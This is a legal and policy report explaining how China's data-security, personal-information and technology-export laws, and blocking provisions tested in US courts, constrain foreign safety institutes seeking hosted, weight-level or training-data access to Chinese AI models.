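# Chinese data-security, data-localization and technology-export laws as barriers to foreign testing of AI models

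## What access does a model tester need, and which Chinese laws govern it?

Since 2016, China's legislature has passed or revised a group of laws that control which data and technology may leave the country. Together, these laws determine how much of a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) model a foreign government can examine and which Chinese agency must agree first, although none of them is about AI testing.

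Governments usually examine AI models through a safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. It tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. By July 2026 it was receiving early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

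The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 NIST, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, put the number of completed evaluations above 40, some of them on models still unreleased. All the partners that the announcement names belong to American companies. CAISI's mandate, which NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also covers the systems of "adversaries", with backdoors and covert foreign influence among the things to look for. A Chinese developer therefore has some reason to ask what a test is for. (The new name in that title follows the US government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'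 means for the Pentagon*.)

If one of these institutes asks a developer in Beijing to let it test an unreleased model, how Chinese law treats the request depends on what the institute wants to use, copy or see.

### What each kind of access reveals

The most limited request is for hosted access, which lets the institute use the model on the developer's own servers, through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), without receiving the model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access: the tester sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Black-box testing can find many dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards.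 It cannot establish that none remain, because no set of questions covers everything a user might type, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. The paper bases these judgements on published evaluations and earlier research, nearly all of it about Western companies, but the technical argument does not depend on the developer's location.

An institute could also wait for the release and test the public version. It would then face the same usage limits and safety filters as ordinary customers, and any harm that earlier testing might have prevented could already have begun.

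It is more useful to request a version without safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to. Removing the refusal training and switching off the classifiers lets the tester find out. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to cause the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

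The institute may want the weights themselves. With them it can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and examine the model's internal activity while it works. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous behaviour that questioning alone had missed. They also rank this kind of access as having the gravest security risks, including theft of the model. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the difficulty of getting this access is greatest before release and disappears on the day of release.

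A developer can give the institute more than answers to questions without handing over a full copy of the model. Through an API, it can let the institute retrain the model on chosen data or see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls access "de facto white-box" when the tester can run any procedure on the model without copying the weights. Whether the tester gets the weights matters in law because handing them over sends a complete copy of the model out of China, while running the same tests on the developer's machines sends out only the results. Even the results can reveal technology. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its internal design.

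Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three grades of disclosure:

- a minimal one, which gives the topics and sources that the developer left out and the sensitive topics it kept in;
- a substantial one, which adds the share of material with both peaceful and harmful uses, and an estimate of how much slipped past the filters;
- a comprehensive one, which adds the full composition of the data, the method of selecting it and a controlled way to search it.

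Only the controlled search brings a tester into contact with the data itself. A developer could describe the rest in a document of a few pages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that testers rarely, if ever, receive access to training data, or even basic documentation of the training. A foreign institute that requested a Chinese model's training data would therefore be asking for more than Western developers normally give, and a refusal would not by itself show that Chinese law was the cause.

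Training records and checkpoints show how a model was made. A training run is the computation that produces the model's weights from data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. A tester can question a series of checkpoints to see when a dangerous ability appeared. Logs and source code would let an inspector compare the developer's account of the run with what the machines recorded, including the amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). An inspector checking compliance with a treaty on large training runs would probably need this material, though a safety institute can do most of its work without it.

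The last request is for a visit to the data centre. A safety institute would visit mainly so that its staff can test the model with deep access while the weights stay on the premises. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that already manage such visits with supervised reading rooms, escorts and background checks. A treaty inspector would have a further reason to visit, since only someone on site can compare the records with the hardware.

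Outside testers have little time to evaluate a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report. If Chinese approval took six weeks, it would come after either testing period had ended.

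### The laws on data

The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law form the core of Chinese data regulation, as Haynes Boone explains in *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*. The most important agency under all three is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews transfers of data abroad.

The Cybersecurity Law has been in force since June 2017. Its first amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added an article on AI and raised fines, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the CAC's Communist Party counterpart, among the principal drafters. The new AI article provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, and for closer monitoring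 of risks, but contains no rule on foreign testers.

Two older provisions are more relevant to the institute's request. Article 39 requires operators of critical information infrastructure to keep personal information and important data inside China, and to get a security assessment before sending any abroad, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Critical infrastructure means systems in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications whose failure could severely endanger the country. The law leaves the exact scope to the State Council, China's cabinet, so an AI developer cannot tell from the text alone whether it is such an operator. Article 28 requires anyone who carries out cybersecurity tests or risk assessments, or who publishes vulnerabilities, to follow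 national rules. Serious breaches can bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $147,000) and a suspension of business. Probing the developer's servers for weaknesses would almost certainly count as a cybersecurity test, but because the article is about network security, it is far from clear that asking a model to write malicious code would.

CSET's translators point out that the law's term for "outside" the country includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Moving data to an office in Hong Kong therefore counts as sending it abroad.

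The Data Security Law followed in September 2021 and reaches much further. It covers any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so training sets, log files and model weights all count as data. Its strict duties apply to two narrower classes. Important data is data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public, and core data is the most strictly protected class. Kokas (2021), in *China's 2021 Data Security Law*, criticises the law for leaving individual regions and industries to work out which data belongs in each class, which invites rivalry between agencies and leaves companies uncertain. The CAC therefore controls data transfers abroad, but other bodies also have a say in how a dataset is classified. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. A safety institute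 is neither, so the wording of that rule does not cover a request from one.

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people in China rights over their personal information and imposes duties on every organisation that handles it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *China's Evolving Data Governance Regime* (2022), compares the law to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and judges the Chinese law more restrictive. A model tester is most likely to encounter the law when handling training data and user logs, because web text and real conversations contain many names, addresses and private details.

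### The laws on technology

Weights, source code and training methods are technology as well as data, and a second ministry, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), controls their export. The Foreign Trade Law, revised in December 2025, sorts technologies into prohibited, restricted and free ones, according to the law firm Buren. Prohibited technologies may not be exported, and restricted ones need a licence. MOFCOM lists both in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue). Geopolitechs, in *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, traces the catalogue's authority directly to this law. Even for a free technology, the parties must register their contract with the trade authorities, according to the English text in the National Law Review.

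MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to journalists, MOFCOM said that what counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The current catalogue lists a few AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, and a draft of October 2026 would add large AI models.

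MOFCOM also runs a separate regime under the Export Control Law of 2020, which mainly covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. In a study for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues trace the law to rules against the spread of weapons and argue that it also gave Beijing a tool of economic pressure. The technology catalogue belongs to trade law and governs who may buy, license or take over Chinese know-how. Dual-use controls also cover physical goods, apply to transit and re-export, and can target a single destination. In August 2026, for example, MOFCOM tightened controls on drones, drone parts and related technologies bound for the United States, as CMS reports in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. By contrast, MOFCOM says its revision of the technology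 catalogue targets no particular country.

The catalogue is more likely than the dual-use list to obstruct an ordinary model test. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counts AI and automation among the fields the dual-use list covers, but every AI technology the firm names is in the catalogue. Dual-use controls could matter more when foreign inspectors visit. The definition of export control that Qiao-Franco and colleagues quote includes services for foreign organisations and individuals, so an engineer who explained a controlled technology to a foreign inspector in Beijing might need a licence even though nothing had crossed the border.

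### Cyber-sovereignty and the official purposes

China's data laws rest on the doctrine of cyber-sovereignty, which treats networks and data as part of a state's territory and subject to its laws. Kokas recounts that the Chinese government asserted the doctrine in a 2010 white paper on the internet. Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Law lists it among the law's aims, along with national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Article 1 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) adds the development and use of data. China's Ministry of Commerce says the purpose of its technology-export rules is to prevent loss of control and improper spread while protecting normal exchange with other countries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, takes a harsher view and considers cyber-sovereignty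 critical to the Communist Party's control of information and suppression of dissent. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one, a foreign institute that asks to copy files from a server in Beijing is asking to act on what the doctrine considers Chinese territory.

### Which law governs which access

One request for access can fall under several laws at once. The matches below between types of access and laws are based on the laws' wording and on what each type of access would move out of China.

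| Level of access | What leaves China | Main law | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The model's answers | Cybersecurity Law; Personal Information Protection Law where answers or logs identify people | CAC |
| Version without safeguards, on the developer's servers | The model's answers, including dangerous ones | As for hosted access; also the export catalogue if the developer hands over listed safeguard technology | CAC; MOFCOM with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
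| Weights | A complete copy of the model | Foreign Trade Law, through the export catalogue, if the catalogue lists the technology; Data Security Law if the weights count as important data | MOFCOM with the Ministry of Science and Technology; CAC |
| Training data | Text, images and other records, or a description of them | Data Security Law; Personal Information Protection Law; Cybersecurity Law for operators of critical infrastructure | CAC, with industry regulators |
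| Training records and checkpoints | Logs, source code and earlier copies of the weights | Data Security Law for logs; export catalogue for code and checkpoints that contain listed technology | CAC; MOFCOM with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Visit to the data centre | Nothing, unless visitors take away notes or copies | Cybersecurity Law for tests on the network; Data Security Law for what visitors take away; Export Control Law if staff share controlled dual-use technology | CAC; MOFCOM |

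## Which data may leave China, and by what procedure?

Most data may leave China without approval. *China Clarifies Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (Huld, 2025) reports that the CAC confirmed in an April 2025 Q&A that "general data" can cross the border freely. In practice, this means data that is neither personal information nor important or core data. The material a safety institute wants tends to mix all of these. A training set or a month of chat logs may contain recipes, home addresses and a description of a power station's control system, and the developer has to work out which category each item belongs to before sending anything.

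### Ordinary, important and core data

The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, makes the definition of important data a little more precise. Under Article 62, the data must belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale, and the harm from its leak or misuse must be direct. A 2024 national standard adds that data affecting only one organisation or individual citizens is generally not important data. Core data is broader, more precise or larger in scale than important data, to the point where its misuse may directly affect political security. By this standard, one user's chat about an illness is only personal information, but a collection that reveals the health of a whole province could be important data.

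Article 63 of the Regulation leaves core data to separate state rules. Huld reports that industrial and telecom companies must store core and important data in China and pass a security assessment before exporting either. A foreign tester has little chance of receiving core data.

Under Article 29, a national coordination mechanism for data security directs the drafting of important-data catalogues, and each region and government department writes one for its own territory or industry. Companies must identify and declare any important data they hold. The authority that confirms the classification must notify the company or publish the result.

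Under Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), which relaxed the export rules in March of that year, a company does not have to seek an assessment for important data unless an authority has notified it that the data is important or has published that classification. Article 37 of the Regulation contains the same rule. The CAC also waives penalties for failing to identify important data if no public standard exists and no authority has given notice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025). Once notified, a company that wants to continue exporting the data has two months to apply for an assessment.

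This protection is weaker than it appears for an AI developer in Beijing, because the city has published a description of important data in AI. The March 2024 rules let pilot free trade zones write "negative lists" of the data that still needs a procedure, and data outside the list is exempt. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2025 list (*中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*) has a chapter on AI training data with two entries for important data. One covers high-value, sensitive R&D data that bears on the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data. The other covers text, images and audio that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked.

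A developer cannot tell from either entry whether its data counts as important data. The entry on text, images and audio repeats the general definition, so the developer must still judge whether a few thousand documents about water treatment, for example, could endanger the public. The entry on research data depends on what counts as "high-value" and "sensitive", and the words "test data" might even cover the developer's own safety results. A foreign institute that asked only for those results could therefore be asking for important data.

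Shanghai's rules of April 2026 define important data partly by the number of people a dataset covers. Personal information may qualify if it covers more than 10 million people, more than 1 million if the information is sensitive, or more than 100,000 if it concerns bank accounts, medical treatment or similar matters (China Briefing, *Shanghai Data Export Negative List*, 2026). A sample of chats for a safety test would normally fall far below these thresholds, but the full logs of a popular chatbot could exceed them.

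### Operators of critical infrastructure

The duty to keep data in China is strictest for operators of critical information infrastructure. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law sets out this duty, which older commentaries cite as Article 37, its number before the January 2026 amendment. These operators may send a copy abroad, but they need a security assessment even if the data concerns only a few people, unless a specific exemption applies.

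A power company may be such an operator without the AI developer that supplies its model becoming one. Even so, Article 16 of the Regulation forbids companies that serve critical infrastructure or state agencies from using or sharing the data they handle without the client's consent.

### Three routes for personal information

Companies that do not operate critical infrastructure can export personal information that is not important data by one of three routes, depending on the number of people and the sensitivity of the data. Sensitive information includes biometrics, religious belief, health, financial accounts, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14. Articles 5, 7 and 8 of the March 2024 rules set the thresholds below.

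| People whose information the company has sent abroad since 1 January | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

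In a security assessment, the company first assesses the risks itself, then applies to the national CAC through the CAC's provincial office. The CAC examines whether the export is lawful and necessary. Huld lists four tests of necessity: the export must relate directly to its purpose, affect individuals as little as possible, include no more data than the purpose requires and last no longer than the purpose requires. An approval is valid for three years. Article 38 of the Regulation limits the company to the purpose, scope, type and scale of data described in its application. This limit is poorly suited to safety testing, because a tester who finds something odd in one batch of records usually wants to see others.

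A standard contract binds the foreign recipient to terms set by the CAC. Certification is an alternative for the same volumes of data, and has been fully available since new measures took effect in January 2026. A professional body examines the exporter's data protection and issues a certificate valid for three years. CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* (2025) recommends certification for repeated transfers to several recipients, or when it is hard to get a suitable foreign party to sign a contract. A foreign government institute might well be reluctant to sign, because it would be accepting obligations drafted by another government.

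Whichever route applies, Article 10 of the March 2024 rules still requires the exporter to inform the people concerned, obtain their consent where the law requires it and assess the effect on their privacy. CMS notes that for certification, the privacy assessment must also consider how the laws of the recipient's country would affect the data.

Several exemptions allow transfers without any of the three routes if they are needed for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking, for managing staff across borders, or for protecting life, health or property in an emergency. None of them fits a safety test. A user's contract with a chatbot company does not depend on a foreign government reading the chats, and a general concern about dangerous models would probably not count as an emergency. Article 36 of the Regulation may eventually be more useful, because it allows a treaty that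 China has joined to govern exports of personal information. An agreement on AI inspection could therefore set out its own procedure for such exports. This provision does not cover important data.

### A request for 40,000 chats

Suppose an institute in London wants to study how people bypass a model's safeguards, and asks a Chinese developer for the chat records of 40,000 users in China. In 2,000 of the records, users mention an illness, a bank account or something else that counts as sensitive. The developer does not operate critical infrastructure, has sent no other personal information abroad this year and has received no notice that the chats are important data.

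The 38,000 ordinary records fall below the 100,000-person threshold and on their own need no procedure. The 2,000 sensitive ones require a standard contract or certification, so the request as a whole does too. If the institute can manage without the sensitive records, the developer can send only the rest, without a contract. The law would still require it to notify the other 38,000 users, get their consent and carry out a privacy assessment, and collecting consent from so many people could take more work than the contract. Removing everything that identifies a person would avoid these requirements, since anonymised information is no longer personal, but software misses some of the ways people identify themselves in free text.

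If 12,000 of the records are sensitive, the national rules require a security assessment because the number passes the 10,000 threshold. CMS says companies may not split the volume to stay below the threshold, so two shipments of 6,000 would still require an assessment. The count also includes what the developer has sent to other recipients since 1 January. A developer that had already exported sensitive information on 9,000 other people would need an assessment even for the original request, because another 2,000 would bring the total to 11,000. The true total is hard to establish because chats also mention people other than the user. If someone describes a named relative's cancer, the relative probably counts too.

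Beijing's list sets higher thresholds for text exported for model training, algorithm development or product testing. An assessment is required from 100,000 people's sensitive information, and a contract or certification from 10,000. If the chats belong to a training set and the developer qualifies to use the list, the 12,000 sensitive records need only a contract or certification. The list has no entry for smaller numbers in those three settings, so on a literal reading the request with 2,000 sensitive records needs no procedure. The developer must first have processed the text according to China's security requirements for generative AI. Whether a foreign government's safety test counts as "product testing" is debatable. Developers also cannot use Beijing's list to send data to organisations that China has listed as restricted or forbidden recipients of personal information.

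If an authority has classed the chats as important data, the numbers stop mattering. The developer needs a security assessment for 40,000 records or for 40, and the exemption for small volumes no longer applies. Under Article 31 of the Regulation it must also examine the institute's integrity, and whether a contract could effectively hold the institute to its security duties. That would be an awkward judgement for a private company to make about a foreign government. (If the institute acted as a law-enforcement body, a separate ban on unapproved disclosure would apply as well.)

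### Prompts that a tester sends from abroad

Hosted access begins when the tester sends a question into China. Most test questions and answers contain no personal information, so the exchange usually consists of general data.

If a prompt contains personal information from abroad, such as a made-up patient file based on a real one, Article 4 of the March 2024 rules applies. It exempts personal information that a company receives from abroad, processes in China and sends out again, provided that the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data during processing. The drafters probably had outsourced data processing in mind, but the wording fits chatbots equally well.

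The model's answer can break that condition. If the tester asks about a clinic in Chengdu and the model reproduces a real patient's diagnosis from its training data, the answer contains Chinese personal information. The exemption for small volumes does not cover sensitive information, so the developer would in theory need a contract or certification for that one patient. Applied strictly, the rule would cover every foreign customer who uses a Chinese chatbot, so the CAC is unlikely to enforce it against ordinary questions. The risk is greater for a test designed to extract memorised personal data, because it seeks this disclosure deliberately.

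### Personal data inside the weights

The same memorised diagnosis is a larger problem when an institute asks for the weights. If weights that can reproduce personal data count as personal information, sending them abroad is an export of personal information, with all the duties described above. Neither the March 2024 rules nor the Regulation mentions model weights.

The 2024 standard defines personal information as information, recorded electronically or in another form, that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A lawyer could argue that a model's weights qualify because they are an electronic record and, if a short prompt reliably produces someone's phone number, they contain that number in some form. The opposing argument is that no part of the file corresponds to any one person, that nobody can read a name in it without running the model, and that most of what the model has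 learned isn't about any particular person. Where extraction is easy and repeatable, the broad definition favours treating the weights as personal information.

Chinese companies publish the weights of leading models for anyone in the world to download. This would be hard to reconcile with a rule that treated those weights as the personal information of everyone mentioned in the training data.

Even if the weights qualified as personal information, the thresholds would be almost impossible to apply, because they are based on the number of people whose information is exported. A developer could count everyone who appears in the training data. For a model trained on web text, that number would exceed a million and require a security assessment. The developer could instead count only the people whose details its own engineers had extracted, perhaps a few hundred. It might then need a contract,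 or no procedure if none of those details were sensitive.

An official who wanted to stop the transfer would have an easier argument in the rules on important data. Beijing's list names "foundation-model data" among its examples, which could mean weights. But the list's chapter on self-driving cars expressly includes "algorithm parameters", a natural description of weights, while its chapter on AI does not use the phrase and defines training data as the samples that go into a model. A developer could reasonably conclude that the AI chapter leaves out weights deliberately, though it would be taking a risk. Even if the CAC approved the transfer, the trade laws would still apply, because a note in the list leaves technology exports to them. Under those laws, the draft controls of October 2026 would restrict models trained on important or core data.

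### Time limits and refusals

The *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022) of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) give the provincial office five working days to check an application, and the national office seven to decide whether to accept it and 45 to assess it. The total of 57 working days is nearly three times what the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most outside evaluations, and the CAC may extend the period in complicated cases. An institute that applied for the first time when a new model was ready would probably receive its answer after the model's release. A single approval can cover several tests over three years if each stays within the original description, so an institute could avoid this delay by applying in advance.

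The CAC's published figures show 298 completed assessments by March 2025, only 13 more than at the end of 2024, according to MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025). Forty-four of the 298 involved important data, and the CAC refused seven of those, or 15.9 per cent. The 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325 of them, or 63.9 per cent, Huld reports. Many of the 184 items it did not approve may have been in the seven refused applications.

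The CAC published these numbers to show that important data can leave China legally, and they do show that. But they are a poor guide to whether a transfer to a safety institute would be approved, because they do not separate out AI or foreign government recipients, and companies that expected a refusal may never have applied.

### What the 2024 rules relaxed

The thresholds were much stricter before March 2024. The original 2022 measures required a company that handled the personal information of more than 1 million people to pass a security assessment before exporting personal information about anyone. Any successful chatbot company would have exceeded that threshold, so the request for 40,000 chats would have gone to the national CAC even if it included no sensitive records. The same request now needs a contract at most, unless it includes at least 10,000 sensitive records or the chats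 are important data. The 2022 measures also counted exports from 1 January of the previous year, so a company's total could build up for almost two years before it reset.

The relaxation did less for important data, where the difficulty is deciding which data count as important. Cory (2026), a trade consultant who argues for fewer restrictions on data flows, regards the vagueness as intentional. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, he describes a system that imposes many obligations on companies while the state keeps as much discretion as it can. He also cites research finding that local branches of the CAC differ in their priorities, with some stressing surveillance and others the growth of the local digital economy. The published lists and the waiver of penalties count against the strongest version of this criticism, since both limit what officials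 can later hold against a company. They do not help much with AI, because the one detailed list relies on vague terms such as "high-value".

Location adds to the uncertainty, because two developers with identical chat logs can face different procedures if one has its registered office in Beijing and the other in Shanghai. Beijing's negative list has a chapter on AI. Shanghai extended its own list to the whole city in 2026, but that list covers reinsurance, shipping, commercial trade and meteorology, not AI. The CAC allows other free trade zones to use a list that one zone has already issued, so Beijing's AI chapter may spread.

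Meanwhile, enforcement has become stricter. In September 2025 the authorities penalised the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval, according to Cory. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shanghai's regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) on the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without the required assessment, the largest penalty so far under the export rules. Companies that seriously violate the Personal Information Protection Law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Since January 2025 the Regulation has required companies that handle important data to assess their risks every year, and measures that took effect in August 2026 set out how they must do it. Police gained new powers in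 October. When inspecting companies that send data abroad, officers may now check data classification, algorithm safety and international user logs, among other things, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026).

Developers can learn little from the Ctrip decision about how to comply, because the regulator did not disclose which data the company had exported or which step it had missed. China Briefing could only infer from the size of the business that Ctrip had exceeded the threshold for an assessment.

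## What happens when a foreign authority asks for data held in China?

The export procedures described so far depend on the kind of data and how many people it concerns. Two further articles apply when a foreign authority requests data. They are blocking provisions, which forbid giving the data to that authority without the home government's approval, even if a company could otherwise send it abroad freely.

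### Articles 36 and 41

Article 36 of the Data Security Law makes China's "competent authorities" responsible for handling data requests from foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies. They must do so under Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The article also bans giving such a body data stored in China without those authorities' approval. *Case of the Day*, on the litigation blog Letters Blogatory, quotes both rules in English. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rules to personal information.

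Neither article sets a minimum volume, so even one file needs approval. They set no deadline for an answer and do not name the approving authority. In civil lawsuits, that authority is normally the Ministry of Justice, which handles requests under the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty through which courts in one country obtain evidence from another. No law specifies who would decide on a request from a foreign AI regulator.

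Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, a company that hands over data without approval faces a warning and a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $735,000), the authorities can revoke the company's business licence, and the managers responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan each. If the data includes personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law's much higher maximum fine also applies.

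Because the prohibition refers to treaties, governments could avoid it by negotiating one. An agreement on AI testing could name a Chinese authority to receive requests and set a time limit for answering them. Without a treaty, the reciprocity clause would let Beijing approve a request in exchange for similar access to foreign models. A safety institute could not use the Hague Convention, which covers only evidence for civil and commercial cases.

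### Three kinds of requester

As written, neither article covers a safety institute's request for voluntary cooperation, so only the ordinary export rules apply. UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with developers and cannot fine a company that declines.

A cautious developer might still hesitate. The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, is also the ordinary word for the work of administrative regulators, so an institute that gained legal powers to demand tests, as Britain has been considering, could count as law enforcement. CAISI has no such powers, but it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. A developer could reasonably ask for a written promise that CAISI would not pass the data to the department's enforcement staff.

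The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

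China almost certainly regards the Commission as a law-enforcement body for this purpose. In May 2026 the Ministry of Justice objected to a Commission investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of security scanners. The ministry's announcement pointed to the Chinese rules against transferring data stored in China to foreign authorities without approval, according to *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. That investigation concerned subsidies, but the Commission was acting as an administrative regulator, as the AI Office does.

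How far Article 36 obstructs the AI Office then depends on where the data is:

- If the developer has published the weights, the Office can download them in Brussels and needs nothing from China.
- If the model runs on servers in Europe, the Office can question it there.
- If the model runs only in China, the answers still do not exist until someone asks for them, so a developer could argue that they are not "data stored" in the country. No Chinese authority has ruled on this.
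- Source code, training records and internal test results kept in Beijing are plainly stored data, and the developer needs approval to hand them over.

The AI Act reduces the problem for basic documentation. Most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the authorities. The representative is a private party, so only the ordinary export rules apply when the developer sends the copy. By the time the AI Office asks for that copy, it is already outside China. A Chinese official might see this as evading Article 36, particularly if the developer sent the file after learning of an investigation.

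The articles are most obviously aimed at the third requester, a court, but American judges have found several reasons not to apply them.

### Blocking provisions in American courts

In American civil lawsuits, each side must give the other any relevant documents it asks for, and the judge steps in only if they disagree. *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB* (2022), the best-known ruling on China's privacy law, came from such a dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Cadence, a software company, accused Syntronic of using its programs without a licence, and the court ordered Syntronic's Beijing subsidiary to send 24 computers to the United States for inspection. Syntronic objected that the computers held its employees' personal information and that the employees had refused to give the consent that Article 39 of the Personal Information Protection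 Law requires for the transfer.

In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB et al.* (2022), a US magistrate judge found no conflict between the court's orders and Chinese law. Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law waives the need for consent where a company must handle information to fulfil obligations provided by law, and the text does not limit these to Chinese obligations. The judge considered an American court order to be such an obligation. The district judge upheld the orders that September.

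The court in *Cadence* ruled on employee consent but not on Article 41's separate requirement of state approval, although lawyers often cite the case as proof that Chinese privacy law does not block disclosure. Syntronic had mentioned the need for official approval in an early filing, but according to a footnote in the order, it did not pursue the argument.

Other judges have considered Article 36 itself, with mixed results. Some decided that it does not apply because the documents go to the opposing party, not the court. Letters Blogatory includes *Motorola v. Hytera* (2023) and *Philips Medical Systems Cleveland Inc. v. Buan* (2022) in this group. It contrasts them with a Vermont decision that found the article unclear once a court has ordered the disclosure. The defendants in *Philips* also relied on secrecy law, but the court found that they had not shown that any state secrets were involved.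 The argument about who receives the documents does not help the AI Office, which requests them for itself.

A US judge can order disclosure even after accepting that foreign law forbids it. Under the Supreme Court's 1987 *Aérospatiale* decision, about a French blocking statute, courts weigh the importance of the information, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available elsewhere and the interests of both countries. For a long time American interests nearly always prevailed. In *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023), a case about the sale of cryptocurrency, the judge followed *Cadence* and added that the defendants would have to disclose the material even if Chinese law prohibited it. TLB's *Another Court Rejects Chinese Data Privacy Law as a Bar to U.S. Discovery* concludes that American courts were giving privacy laws as little weight as other blocking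 rules. A Missouri court ruled similarly in *Nidec v. Broad Ocean* (2024). The Chinese defendants had produced a letter from a city commerce bureau, but Letters Blogatory notes that the letter told them to comply with the law without explaining what that meant. The court held that the defendants had only speculated about penalties and that they had chosen to sell in the United States.

In a U.S. securities case, investors accused the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi of hiding a Chinese cybersecurity order before it listed its shares in New York. DiDi found more than 40,000 relevant documents and submitted them to the Chinese authorities for approval, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation* (2025). After the review, DiDi handed over about 37,000 documents in full and 1,500 with parts blacked out, and withheld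 about 2,100.

This time the court accepted that Chinese law prohibited DiDi from disclosing the remaining documents, since even the plaintiffs' expert agreed that DiDi needed approval. It declined to order their release for the time being, but told DiDi to describe them properly, because the existing list called almost all of them "government information". In another ruling that month, the same court considered two written questions that DiDi had refused to answer on the basis of Article 36. According to Favro's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*, the court ordered DiDi to answer the question about specific government inquiries into its data security, which was central to the case, but refused to order an answer to the one about meetings with officials in general.

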